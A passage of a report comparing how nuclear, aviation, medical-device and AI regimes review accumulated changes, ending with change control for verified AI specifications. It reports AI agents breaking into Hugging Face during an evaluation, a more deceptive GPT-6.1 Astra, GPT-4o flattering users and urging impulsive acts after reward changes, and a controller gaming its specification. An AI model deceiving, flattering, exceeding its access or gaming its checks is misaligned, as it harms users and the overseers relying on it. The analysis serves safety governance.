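- **Between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000:** It considers the change only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 1 in 10,000.
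- **Above 1 in 100,000:** It would not normally consider the change.

The thresholds for large early releases of radioactive material are each ten times lower. The NRC describes all the thresholds as indicative and weighs them alongside safety margins and the plant's layers of defence.

Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 20 per million reactor-years, or once in 50,000 years. Over several years its operator applies for twelve separate changes, each adding 0.9 per million.

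| Changes so far | Increase from the latest change (per million years) | Total increase (per million years) | Plant's total (per million years) | Region if all were one change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 20.9 | Below 1 in a million |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 21.8 | Middle |
| 11 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 29.9 | Middle |
| 12 | 0.9 | 10.8 | 30.8 | Above 1 in 100,000 |

Each change falls in the most lenient region. Together they raise the plant's expected core damage frequency by about 1.1 in 100,000 per year, to about once in 32,500 years. The NRC would not normally consider an increase that large in a single application.

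The guide at least makes the accumulation visible. The NRC wants the decision process to "track and consider the cumulative effect" of such changes. An applicant should report the calculated effect of every earlier change that it submitted for approval but has not yet built into the risk model. If the results are close to a threshold, the applicant should also discuss the cumulative impact of previous changes and the trend. A reviewer of the twelfth application could see the total of 10.8 and refuse it.

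But the reviewer doesn't have to refuse, because the guide sets no limit on the total increase. Once the operator has updated the model, the earlier increases become part of the baseline. The plant's total risk would not pass 1 in 10,000 until the 89th change, and even then the guide shifts the focus to reducing risk only if the total is considerably higher than that.

The outcome also depends on how the operator groups the changes. If all twelve were related and the operator submitted them as a combined request, the NRC would compare their joint effect with the thresholds, and they would fail. The NRC has some rules to stop operators from misusing combined requests. For example, operators should not offset a higher risk from a fairly likely event, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, against a lower risk from an unlikely one, such as an earthquake. But the NRC has no rule that requires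 operators to combine related changes.

The guide does not cover minimal changes under section 50.59. They affect the count only when somebody updates the risk model to match the plant. Commenters on the 1998 draft suggested using the guide's thresholds to define "minimal", which would have put both kinds of change on one scale. NRC declined because section 50.59 deals with the accidents a plant is designed to withstand, while the guide also covers more severe ones. NRC also said that combining the two would have required more fundamental changes to the rule.

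As of 9 July 2026, eCFR listed the latest amendments to section 50.59 as those of July and December 2024. The thresholds for core damage come from Revision 3 of the guide, issued in January 2018. Both may soon be out of date, because an executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale within 18 months. The agency has already accepted an alternative to the section 50.59 criteria for some newer designs. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* explains that these plants' licences will depend more on probabilistic risk assessment, so the existing criteria may not readily apply to them. Operators will need exemptions or licence conditions to use the alternative.

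### The changed product rule and the 737 MAX

Aircraft designs stay in production for decades while safety standards advance. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967, and Boeing has developed later versions by amending the same type certificate, the document that approves a design. The changed product rule, section 21.101 of title 14, determines how much of a modified aircraft must meet current standards.

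By default, the change and every area it affects must comply with the standards in force on the date of the application. But an applicant may use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not significant. Older standards can also apply to areas that the change does not affect, and to areas where complying with the newer ones would be impractical or would add little to safety.

The FAA must consider a design change in the context of all previous relevant design changes when deciding whether it is significant. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold. In an example from the FAA's advisory circular on the rule, AC 21.101-1B, a manufacturer proposes to increase an aircraft's weight by 5 percent, after earlier increases of 10 and 15 percent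 that did not lead to newer standards being applied. The FAA treats the proposal as an increase of about 30 percent (33 percent if each increase applies to the latest weight). The count goes back to the last time the relevant standards were upgraded, so a manufacturer cannot lower the total by dividing a large increase into small ones.

That is close to a fixed baseline, but its purpose is to select the standards. It does not ensure that anyone studies how the changes work together. This gap became important after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Boeing had originally designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the horizontal tail in one activation from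 about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

The FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, which reported in October 2019. The team found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product process, and that the process worked for discrete changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, system integration or human factors. It also found that the certification documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function.

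The team recommended revising the rule so that reviewers evaluate every change in the context of the whole aircraft, including its flight and maintenance crews. It also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety improvements and needs a new certificate. The recommendation is sound, but it is not evidence that accumulated change caused the crashes. A competent review of MCAS by itself should have questioned its reliance on one sensor, much as a competent review of the bypass would have been enough at Flixborough. A whole-aircraft review would have helped most in assessing whether the crew could recognise the failure among several simultaneous warnings.

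### Medical devices and the last cleared version

Most medical devices of moderate risk reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. Federal regulations (21 CFR 807.81) require a new submission before the manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change to the intended use. The manufacturer itself decides whether a change needs a submission, and if it decides against one, it keeps a written record of its reasons.

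In its October 2017 guidance on when to submit a change, the FDA advises manufacturers to compare the changed device with the version in their most recent clearance and to evaluate the cumulative impact of all the changes since then. The guidance is based on a binding regulation but is not itself binding.

Suppose the FDA has cleared a catheter with a wall 0.50 mm thick, and the manufacturer thins it by 0.02 mm three times. At the third change, the manufacturer should assess the full reduction of 0.06 mm, because the earlier changes didn't move the baseline. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, a change that the operator approves itself becomes part of the baseline for the next one. The FDA's approach is better at revealing a series of unreported changes. It also encourages manufacturers to submit small changes, because not submitting them eventually becomes hard to justify as they accumulate.

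The baseline does move when the FDA clears a new version. If it clears the catheter at 0.44 mm, the next comparison starts there. A competitor can also use that catheter as its predicate, and a third company can use the competitor's. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, concluded in 2011 that the process of clearing devices based on equivalence to earlier ones generally did not evaluate safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing that process.

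Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg gave the best-known illustration in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013. They traced the ancestry of a metal-on-metal hip implant, the DePuy ASR XL, through 95 earlier devices and more than five decades. DePuy had recalled the implant in 2010 because too many patients needed further surgery. A long ancestry does not by itself show that drift caused the failure, since a clinical trial of the finished implant might have exposed the problem however many predicates it had. But it does show how far a design can travel when each step needs only to resemble an earlier one. (The FDA can also approve some planned changes to medical AI in advance.)

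### What a chemical plant could copy

| Regime | Baseline | Unit of measurement | What triggers outside review | What happens to earlier changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 50.59 | The plant as it now is | Radiation dose for consequences, judgement for frequency | More than a minimal increase, or one of the other listed effects | They become part of the baseline |
| Regulatory Guide 1.174 | The current risk model | Frequency of core damage and of large early releases | A change that needs NRC approval | The operator tracks them, with no limit on their total |
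| Changed product rule | The design when the relevant standards were last upgraded | Mostly judgement, with some physical quantities such as weight | An application to change the certified design | They count towards whether the change is significant |
| Device clearance | The last cleared version | Judgement about safety and effectiveness | A change that could significantly affect either | They count until the next clearance |

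The aviation and device rules have better baselines than the nuclear guide because theirs stay fixed when small changes are made, but the nuclear guide uses a better unit, estimated risk. A regulator could combine the two by keeping the risk estimate from the original licence as the baseline and limiting the total increase since then, but none of these regimes does so.

A plant could use a baseline like the FDA's with fairly little effort. Reviewers would compare each proposal with the plant as it stood at the last full hazard analysis, as well as with the plant today. They would need a list of changes, which plants already keep, but they wouldn't need to calculate risk. The comparison would still leave out changes that nobody submitted.

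The nuclear total is harder to copy. Reactor operators can add up their risks because most serious accidents at a reactor involve the same event, damage to the core. A pump that fails more often and a cable that is more exposed to fire both change the frequency of that event. NRC also notes that adding the average contributions from different hazards and operating states is mathematically correct, because they are independent. The plants also have detailed risk models, which the agency expects them to keep consistent with the plant as built and operated.

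A chemical plant has no single event like core damage. It may have a toxic gas that could drift into a town, a tank that could burn and a chemical reactor that could run out of control, and a change can make one accident more likely and another less likely. Adding these risks together requires a common measure, such as expected deaths per year. Some companies do this with quantitative risk analysis, but OSHA's standard requires only a qualitative evaluation of the possible effects when controls fail. Chemical plants also differ more from one another than nuclear reactors do, so engineers have less shared data for estimating failure rates.

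Even the nuclear total is incomplete. The NRC acknowledges that analysts cannot yet explicitly assess how organisational performance affects a plant's risk, so the departure of Nypro's works engineer, probably the most damaging change at Flixborough, would have added nothing to the total.

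## How are changes to AI systems reviewed today?

The FDA ordinarily compares a changed medical device with the last version it cleared. Manufacturers of AI-enabled devices may want to retrain a model several times a year and can't wait for a new clearance each time, so the agency lets them get some changes approved in advance. European law has a similar provision. Outside medicine, the companies that build the most capable models mostly decide for themselves when a change needs a new safety assessment.

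### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

A predetermined change control plan is a document that the manufacturer submits along with the device. According to the official notice in the Federal Register (2024), it should contain:

- a description of the planned modifications
- the method for developing, validating and implementing them
- an assessment of their impact

If the FDA authorises a medical device with a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make the modifications described in the plan without a new submission for each one. Modifications outside the plan are subject to the ordinary rules. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

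The method, called the modification protocol, must cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures for each modification, according to Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA reviews the protocol but not the later versions, so it relies heavily on the test each new version has to pass.

A hypothetical program finds 92 percent of the tumours on a set of lung scans when the FDA clears it. Each retraining reduces false alarms but lowers the detection rate by one percentage point. If the protocol accepts any version at most one point worse than the version in use, five retrainings can bring the rate down to 87 percent. If it instead allows a drop of at most one point from the cleared version, the second retraining fails.

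The FDA's guidance recommends that the impact assessment compare the unmodified device to the device with each modification, explain how one modification affects another, and discuss the cumulative impact of implementing them all. American chemical plants have no equivalent instruction. But the guidance isn't binding, and the manufacturer writes the assessment before the modifications exist. The manufacturer can work out how a new type of scanner would interact with a lower alarm threshold, but not how training on next year's scans will change the model, so it also needs to test the combined version at each update.

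Congress authorised these plans in December 2022. Under the same law, a competitor that uses the device as its predicate must use the version that the FDA originally authorised, not one modified under the plan. This protects the baseline, because planned changes can't lengthen a chain of predicates like the one Ardaugh and colleagues traced for the hip implant.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

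Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale in the European Union, its provider must check it against the AI Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system reaches the market that the provider did not plan for in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

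A recital to the Act, reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, gives a new operating system or software architecture as possible examples. It exempts changes to the algorithm and performance of systems that continue to learn in use, if the provider determined those changes in advance and assessed them during the conformity assessment. This is close to the FDA's approach, but neither the definition nor the recital mentions the combined effect of several changes.

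A cautious provider would use the initial assessment as a fixed baseline and ask whether the system, after all its updates, is still the one it assessed. Another might ask only whether the latest update affects compliance, and conclude each time that it doesn't. *Article 96*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle the matter. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the guidelines were still in preparation and that legislators had postponed the high-risk rules to late 2027 or 2028. There is therefore no enforcement record yet.

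The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A company that modifies somebody else's model may take on a provider's duties, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold for this of one-third of the computing power used to train the original. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that this figure is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the modification could substantially change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The article also notes that some modifications change a model's behaviour a lot with little computing, so there is good reason not to rely on the threshold alone.

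### What prompts a developer to assess a model again

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, finds that developers typically plan evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Early policies also set how much a model could change before the next evaluation, measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for evaluations at least every time effective compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

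| Developer | Earlier trigger | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Every doubling of effective compute (2023) | Reason to believe that the basis for accepting the risk no longer holds, and a check every six months |
| Anthropic | Every fourfold increase, and every three months to allow for fine-tuning (2023). From 2024, a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated fine-tuning | A risk report every three to six months, with further analysis if a new model is significantly more capable (2026) |
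| Google DeepMind | Every sixfold increase, and every three months of fine-tuning progress (2024) | The first external release of a new frontier model, then any later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance (2025) |

The old triggers worked much like cumulative limits. If every update raised effective compute by 30 percent, no single update would look like a new generation, but OpenAI would have had to evaluate the third because effective compute would by then be 2.2 times its starting level. Anthropic's rule would have applied at the sixth update and Google DeepMind's at the seventh.

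Anthropic's 2024 policy also had a clear baseline, the last model to undergo a comprehensive assessment. The policy measured fine-tuning in calendar months because the company acknowledged that it had no more precise way to measure the effect. Six months of fine-tuning might change a model enormously or hardly at all. However, the six-month trigger applied even if nobody thought anything important had changed, so it could catch gradual change.

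The replacements depend more on judgement. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, commits the company to an updated report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting a model's risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses that materially increase the risk, and a serious incident. The company may also run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model.

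For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether the report needs updating. It can skip the update if capabilities have not materially changed since the last report, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. The first exemption should stop applying once small changes add up to a material one, provided that somebody compares the current model with the one in the last report. If OpenAI releases models frequently, the second exemption could apply often. Each new model would get its own assessment, but later changes would then be compared with that model rather than the earlier one.

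A better feature of the framework requires OpenAI to document foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its justification. A later reviewer could then check a proposed change against that list, much as an engineer can check a new pump against the design basis of a relief valve.

Absolute thresholds also limit accumulated change. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "High" and "Critical" capability levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. These requirements apply regardless of how many changes it took to reach the level. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds and, according to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), has committed to having bodies such as its AGI Safety Council approve the response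 when a model reaches one. Such thresholds work if someone measures every version against them, but they cover only the listed capabilities.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training runs

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, showing that a model can do harm before its release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, proposed requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scores well. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability makes a model harder to predict.

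The documentation would cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it, and monitors the run. According to Bu's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another staff member writes a dissent, looking for flaws in the argument and giving an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety, and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

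At Flixborough, a rule like that would have required Blackman's colleagues to respond to his concern about restarting. The veto is also valuable, although the research leader has an obvious interest in the run going ahead.

Two of the guidelines deal with change during a training run. Bu reports that if somebody discovers a new problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI would activate a plan to pause all affected runs. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time. These guidelines are useful because a model changes continuously during training without anyone proposing each step, which resembles creeping change at a plant.

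OpenAI's proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. OpenAI later said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before its release to outsiders.

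How well this will work is unknown. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but worried about their reliance on listing risks. He also doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. HAZOPs have the same weakness, since they too rely on listing risks.

### Which baseline each regime uses

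| Regime | What reviewers compare the new version with | How far earlier changes count |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | The authorised device, without any of the planned changes | The guidance asks for their cumulative impact, estimated in advance |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system in the initial conformity assessment | Unsettled until the Commission issues guidelines |
| OpenAI's governance framework | The model at the last report update | Until the next update |
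| Anthropic's risk reports | The models in the latest report | Until the next report |
| Google DeepMind's framework | An earlier version, or a fixed alert threshold | Fully at the alert threshold, otherwise only if staff measure from the last assessed version |
| OpenAI's training safety cases | No earlier version, because the case concerns the run as it stands | Only through their effect on the current model |

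The FDA's plan comes closest to assessing total change since a fixed baseline. The developers' frameworks can do so for a while, but each new report may reset the baseline. None of them limits how far a model's behaviour may drift from an original version.

Comparing a model with its predecessor still catches large regressions. Mowshowitz quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. A slightly smaller regression in each of several releases would be harder to spot with such comparisons.

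### Several improvements and a flattering chatbot

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to training separately, then combines them in one model and evaluates that model for launch. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

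An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal takes one point off a flattering answer, and each of three changes adds 0.4. With only one of the changes, a flattering answer still loses 0.6 points. With all three, it gains 0.2 points, and training starts to encourage flattery.

| Test before launch | What it showed | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of skills, chat and personality | Generally good results | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
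| Hands-on trials by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Sycophancy was not an explicit item, and some testers worried more about tone and style |
| Safety evaluations | Nothing that stopped the launch | They concentrated on malicious users and high-stakes questions such as suicide |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measures did not distinguish a helpful answer from a flattering one |

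Another weakness of the A/B test was that OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of its measures in these tests, and it had just trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore score well. The expert testers provided more independent evidence, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

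The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A refinery could rarely undo a bad modification so quickly. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so many people were exposed within a few days.

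This looks like the route in which reviewers approve changes separately and the combination causes harm, except that OpenAI did test the combined model. As with the fuel from Altona, the tests did not cover what had gone wrong.

It is also uncertain how much the combination mattered. OpenAI wrote that each change "may have played a part", and its account includes no experiment that separates their effects. The new feedback signal alone might have caused the problem. Retraining the model three times, leaving out a different change each time, would have helped settle this. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines call for experiments of this kind after serious misalignment incidents, according to Bu.

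After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with traits such as honesty, reliability and personality block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative. It also concluded that no launch is really "small". The lesson is sensible, but a company that took it literally and fully assessed every update would soon face the same backlog as a refinery that requires a HAZOP for every valve.

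### A change to Grok that skipped review

The Grok incident followed a single change rather than an accumulation of small ones. At about 3.15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody altered the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a model receives with each user's message. Grok then began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts.

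In a statement the next day, xAI called the modification unauthorised. It said that the new wording had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which broke company policy, and that the person responsible had circumvented the existing review of prompt changes. The statement did not explain how. A single edited prompt was enough to cause the harm, so counting earlier changes would not have helped. A reviewer who read the new instruction would almost certainly have noticed the problem.

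xAI promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. Review is much easier to enforce in software than at a plant. A company can configure its servers to reject any prompt that a second person hasn't approved, but a plant usually can't physically stop a fitter from installing the wrong part. xAI also said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could read them and comment on every change. Outsiders are like inspectors who can see a plant's drawings but not the plant, so they have to trust that the published prompt is the one Grok is using.

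## How could change review govern the specification and world model of a verified AI system?

A verified AI system would come with a proof of safety, or a calculated limit on the chance of harm, whereas testing a chatbot can only sample what it might do. The proof starts from premises about what is safe and how the world behaves, and people will need to revise those premises as they learn more and find new uses for the system. A verifier can check what follows from a revised premise, but people must review whether the premise itself is acceptable. Management of change offers a way to organise that review.

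### What the proof covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes systems with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world. The safety specification formally defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof or bound that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

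Suppose an AI system controls a chemical reactor. The world model might consist of equations for how heat builds up and how the cooling responds, and the specification might forbid temperatures above a set limit. The verifier proves that, with the AI system in control, every course of events the model allows meets the specification. The proof doesn't require anyone to understand how the AI system reaches its decisions, but it doesn't cover events that the model leaves out or harm that the specification omits.

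Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to allow for too many possible effects rather than too few. Human behaviour is hard to predict, so the model could list a range of possible behaviours, and the verifier would check them all.

They also calculate how likely a proof is to hold in the real world if the model may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, a proof that covers n steps should hold with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and the proof covers 100,000 steps, that probability is at least 90 percent. If ten revisions to the model each raised ε by 10 percent, this minimum would fall to about 77 percent, even though the proof might not change.

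### What the researchers have planned for revisions

The 2024 paper allows for changes to the world model. One of its suggestions is to learn the model from data and continue training it while the system runs. The premises of the verification could then shift without anyone proposing a revision, much like creeping change at a plant.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system for signs that its world model is inaccurate and keeping a trustworthy backup ready to take over. The backup is needed because some systems, such as the controller of a self-driving car on the road, would be dangerous to switch off. A developer could also deploy a system for a limited period, after which it would shut down or enter a safe mode unless the verifier approved it again. These measures would be useful in a review process, but the paper's main text sets out no procedure for deciding whether to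 accept a revised specification or model.

Such a procedure would matter more if the approach succeeded. According to the paper, costs should fall once developers have a satisfactory specification, because they can verify new systems against the same one. One bad revision would then weaken the guarantee of every system that shares the specification.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA, not the French accident database) funds work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits in a given application, such as balancing an electricity grid (ARIA, 2024). It changed course in May 2026 because, according to its revised statement of aims (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*), AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become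 less likely. The agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to building tools for formal modelling and verification, which it will apply first to cybersecurity.

The new plan deals with revision more directly. Ammann expects that, as AI takes over proving, trust will concentrate in the specifications and assumptions, "exactly the artifacts humans need to understand and audit carefully". The planned tools would preserve every version and a record of how it came about. If two people's revisions conflicted, the tools would identify the violated constraint. This could catch two changes that are safe separately but not together, if somebody had written down the constraint that links them.

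The tools could also refuse to store a statement without a proof. But as Ammann notes, a stored theorem is true only if its axioms are, and a new temperature limit is a premise that no proof can justify. The programme separately funds research on how affected people should deliberate about acceptable risk. All of these are aims rather than results, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

### Sorting revisions by logic

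Formal statements allow a better test for a replacement in kind than physical parts do, because the verifier can try to prove that the old version implies the new one and that the new one implies the old. The results determine the type of revision. The classification below follows from elementary logic and is not a published standard.

| Revision | Example for the reactor | The existing proof | What a reviewer has to decide |
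|---|---|---|---|
| Proven equivalent | A limit of 180 °C becomes 453.15 kelvin | Still valid | Whether every term still refers to the same thing |
| Weaker specification | The limit rises to 182 °C | Still valid | Whether the newly permitted behaviour is acceptable |
| Stronger specification | The limit falls to 178 °C | May fail | Whether any controller can comply, and how it will do so |
| World model that admits fewer possibilities | Cooling water never exceeds 25 °C, where the old model allowed 30 | Still valid | Whether the excluded cases can happen |
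| World model that admits more possibilities | Cooling water may reach 35 °C | May fail | Whether the new cases are realistic, and what to do if the proof fails |
| Mixed | The limit rises for short peaks and falls for long ones | May fail | All of the questions that apply to its parts |

A revision corresponds to a replacement in kind only if the verifier proves it equivalent to the version it replaces. If the verifier cannot do so in the time available, the revision should go to a reviewer. This test is strict enough to catch small slips such as rounding 453.15 up to 454, which the verifier would show weakens the specification by 0.85 °C.

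Weakening the specification S or narrowing the world model W always makes verification easier, because if W lies inside S, it also lies inside any larger S, and any smaller W lies inside S too. A system that has already passed will pass again even if the revision is reckless, so rerunning the verifier provides no evidence that such a revision is acceptable.

A specification's meaning can also change while its formulas stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues describe specifications written in logic that use neural networks to recognise concepts that are hard to define. If developers retrain one of those networks, the specification accepts different events even though no formula has changed. Moving the sensor that supplies the value of "temperature" would have a similar effect, so both changes should count as revisions.

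Changes to probabilities are harder to classify. Halving the estimated chance that a cooling pump fails removes no cases from the model, but it makes a risk bound easier to meet. A sensible rule would treat any revision that lowers the calculated risk without changing the system as if it removed cases.

The most extreme error is a world model that contradicts itself. It allows no course of events, so W is empty and lies inside every S. Every controller would pass, including one that heated the reactor without limit. Reviewers could guard against this by checking that the revised model allows the reactor's recorded history.

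### Why a stricter specification can cause trouble

A revision that looks safe, such as lowering the limit from 180 to 178 °C, still needs review, partly because it may leave no controller able to comply. On a hot day, the reactor might be unable to stay below 178 °C without breaking another rule, such as a limit on the temperature of the water it discharges. The verifier would then reject every controller, and the operators would have to shut down, switch to the backup or write an exception. They would probably write any exception in a hurry, as Nypro's staff did when they designed the bypass.

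A controller might also meet the specification by moving the risk elsewhere. It could keep the reactor cooler by venting gas more often or by taking cooling water from the unit next door. If the specification covers only the reactor's temperature, the proof will still succeed. *LiveFMBench* (2026), a test of how well AI writes formal specifications, lists an overlooked frame condition among the subtle errors that can invalidate later verification. A frame condition states what an action must leave unchanged, which here would include the other unit's cooling water.

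Dalrymple and colleagues recognise this problem as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A temperature limit may reliably indicate safe operation until a powerful optimiser is used to satisfy it. Reviewers of a stricter specification should therefore compare the controller's behaviour before and after the change, including quantities that the specification leaves out.

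### Ten revisions that all pass

In a hypothetical example, harm begins when the reactor reaches 200 °C. The specification permits a predicted peak of 180 °C, and the world model's predictions may be wrong by up to 10 °C, so the actual peak could reach 190 °C. An automatic gate accepts a revision only if the permitted peak plus the maximum prediction error is no more than 198 °C.

Over two years, production engineers raise the permitted peak five times, by 2 °C each time. In between, the modelling team cuts the uncertainty five times, by 1 °C each time.

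| Revisions so far | Permitted peak (°C) | Stated uncertainty (°C) | Worst case at the gate (°C) | Worst case with the original uncertainty (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 10 | 190 | 190 |
| 2 | 182 | 9 | 191 | 192 |
| 4 | 184 | 8 | 192 | 194 |
| 6 | 186 | 7 | 193 | 196 |
| 8 | 188 | 6 | 194 | 198 |
| 10 | 190 | 5 | 195 | 200 |

Every revision passes. The highest sum checked at the gate is 196 °C, after the ninth revision, and the last proof gives a worst case of 195 °C. But if the true uncertainty is still 10 °C, the worst case is 200 °C, the temperature at which harm begins.

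The two kinds of revision interact. Without any cuts in uncertainty, the fifth increase would have brought the sum to 200 °C and the gate would have rejected it. It passes only if at least two cuts come first. The modelling team may have thought it was only refining its estimates, but its cuts allowed the reactor to run hotter.

The cuts may also have been correct, in which case the original worst case was really 185 °C and 5 °C of the original 15 °C safety margin remains. The revisions have used two-thirds of the margin if the modelling team was right and all of it if the team was wrong, and nobody decided to accept either outcome.

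A fixed ceiling normally protects against a series of small changes if the figures compared with it are correct, but here the revisions change one of those figures. The five cuts could easily share a mistake, for instance if each cites the same test runs. Those runs might also have peaked below 180 °C, and a model accurate to within 5 °C there may be much less accurate at 190 °C, because reactions usually speed up as they get hotter.

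A cumulative limit would have exposed the problem earlier. Suppose the site assesses every increase using the original uncertainty estimate and allows a total increase of 5 °C, half the original margin. The first two increases add 4 °C and pass. The third would bring the total to 6 °C, so it needs a full analysis while the worst case by the original estimate is still 194 °C.

### A procedure for revising the premises

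The procedure proposed here applies management of change to the specification and world model. Researchers and companies have tried several of its steps separately, but mostly in other settings.

The software that deploys the AI system could accept a proof only if its premises exactly match the latest approved versions of the specification and world model. Any difference would trigger a request for review, so nobody could forget to submit one. *Specification is Law* (2022) describes a prototype of such a check for smart contracts, programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. The prototype accepts an upgrade only after verifying that the new code meets the contract's specification, and the paper reports promising results on contracts for two common standards. But the prototype keeps the specification fixed, so it doesn't address the hardest question, which is how to govern changes to the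 specification itself. It also cannot upgrade a contract's stored data structures.

The person proposing a revision then records the reason for it, the evidence, the revision's logical type and any new behaviour it permits. They should also record whether the premise has become less trustworthy, for example because a learned network now replaces an equation that experts had audited. *Practitioners' Perspectives on Change Impact Analysis for Safety-Critical Software* (2016) describes a company that makes industrial control systems. The company has more than a million lines of code and analyses every change before making it. The analysis form has questions about whether the problem is safety-critical, how the change affects general system functions, and which library items it affects. The completed forms are a crucial part of the safety case the company presents to an outside assessor.

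Next, someone traces which safety claims rest on the revised premise. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) explains that after a change, old claims may no longer make sense, reflect how people intend to use the system, or agree with new data. *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm called GSN-IA that takes the old and new system models and the links between the model and the safety case. It follows those links to mark each part of the argument for revision, rechecking or reuse. According to *ACCESS* (2024), people still do most of this work by hand, sometimes with no record of the links.

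How much must be rechecked after a revision depends on what the revision changes. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an updated component may need only local checks if it still satisfies its interface contract, while a changed abstraction boundary may invalidate several claims. Most revisions to a shared world model are likely to change such a boundary.

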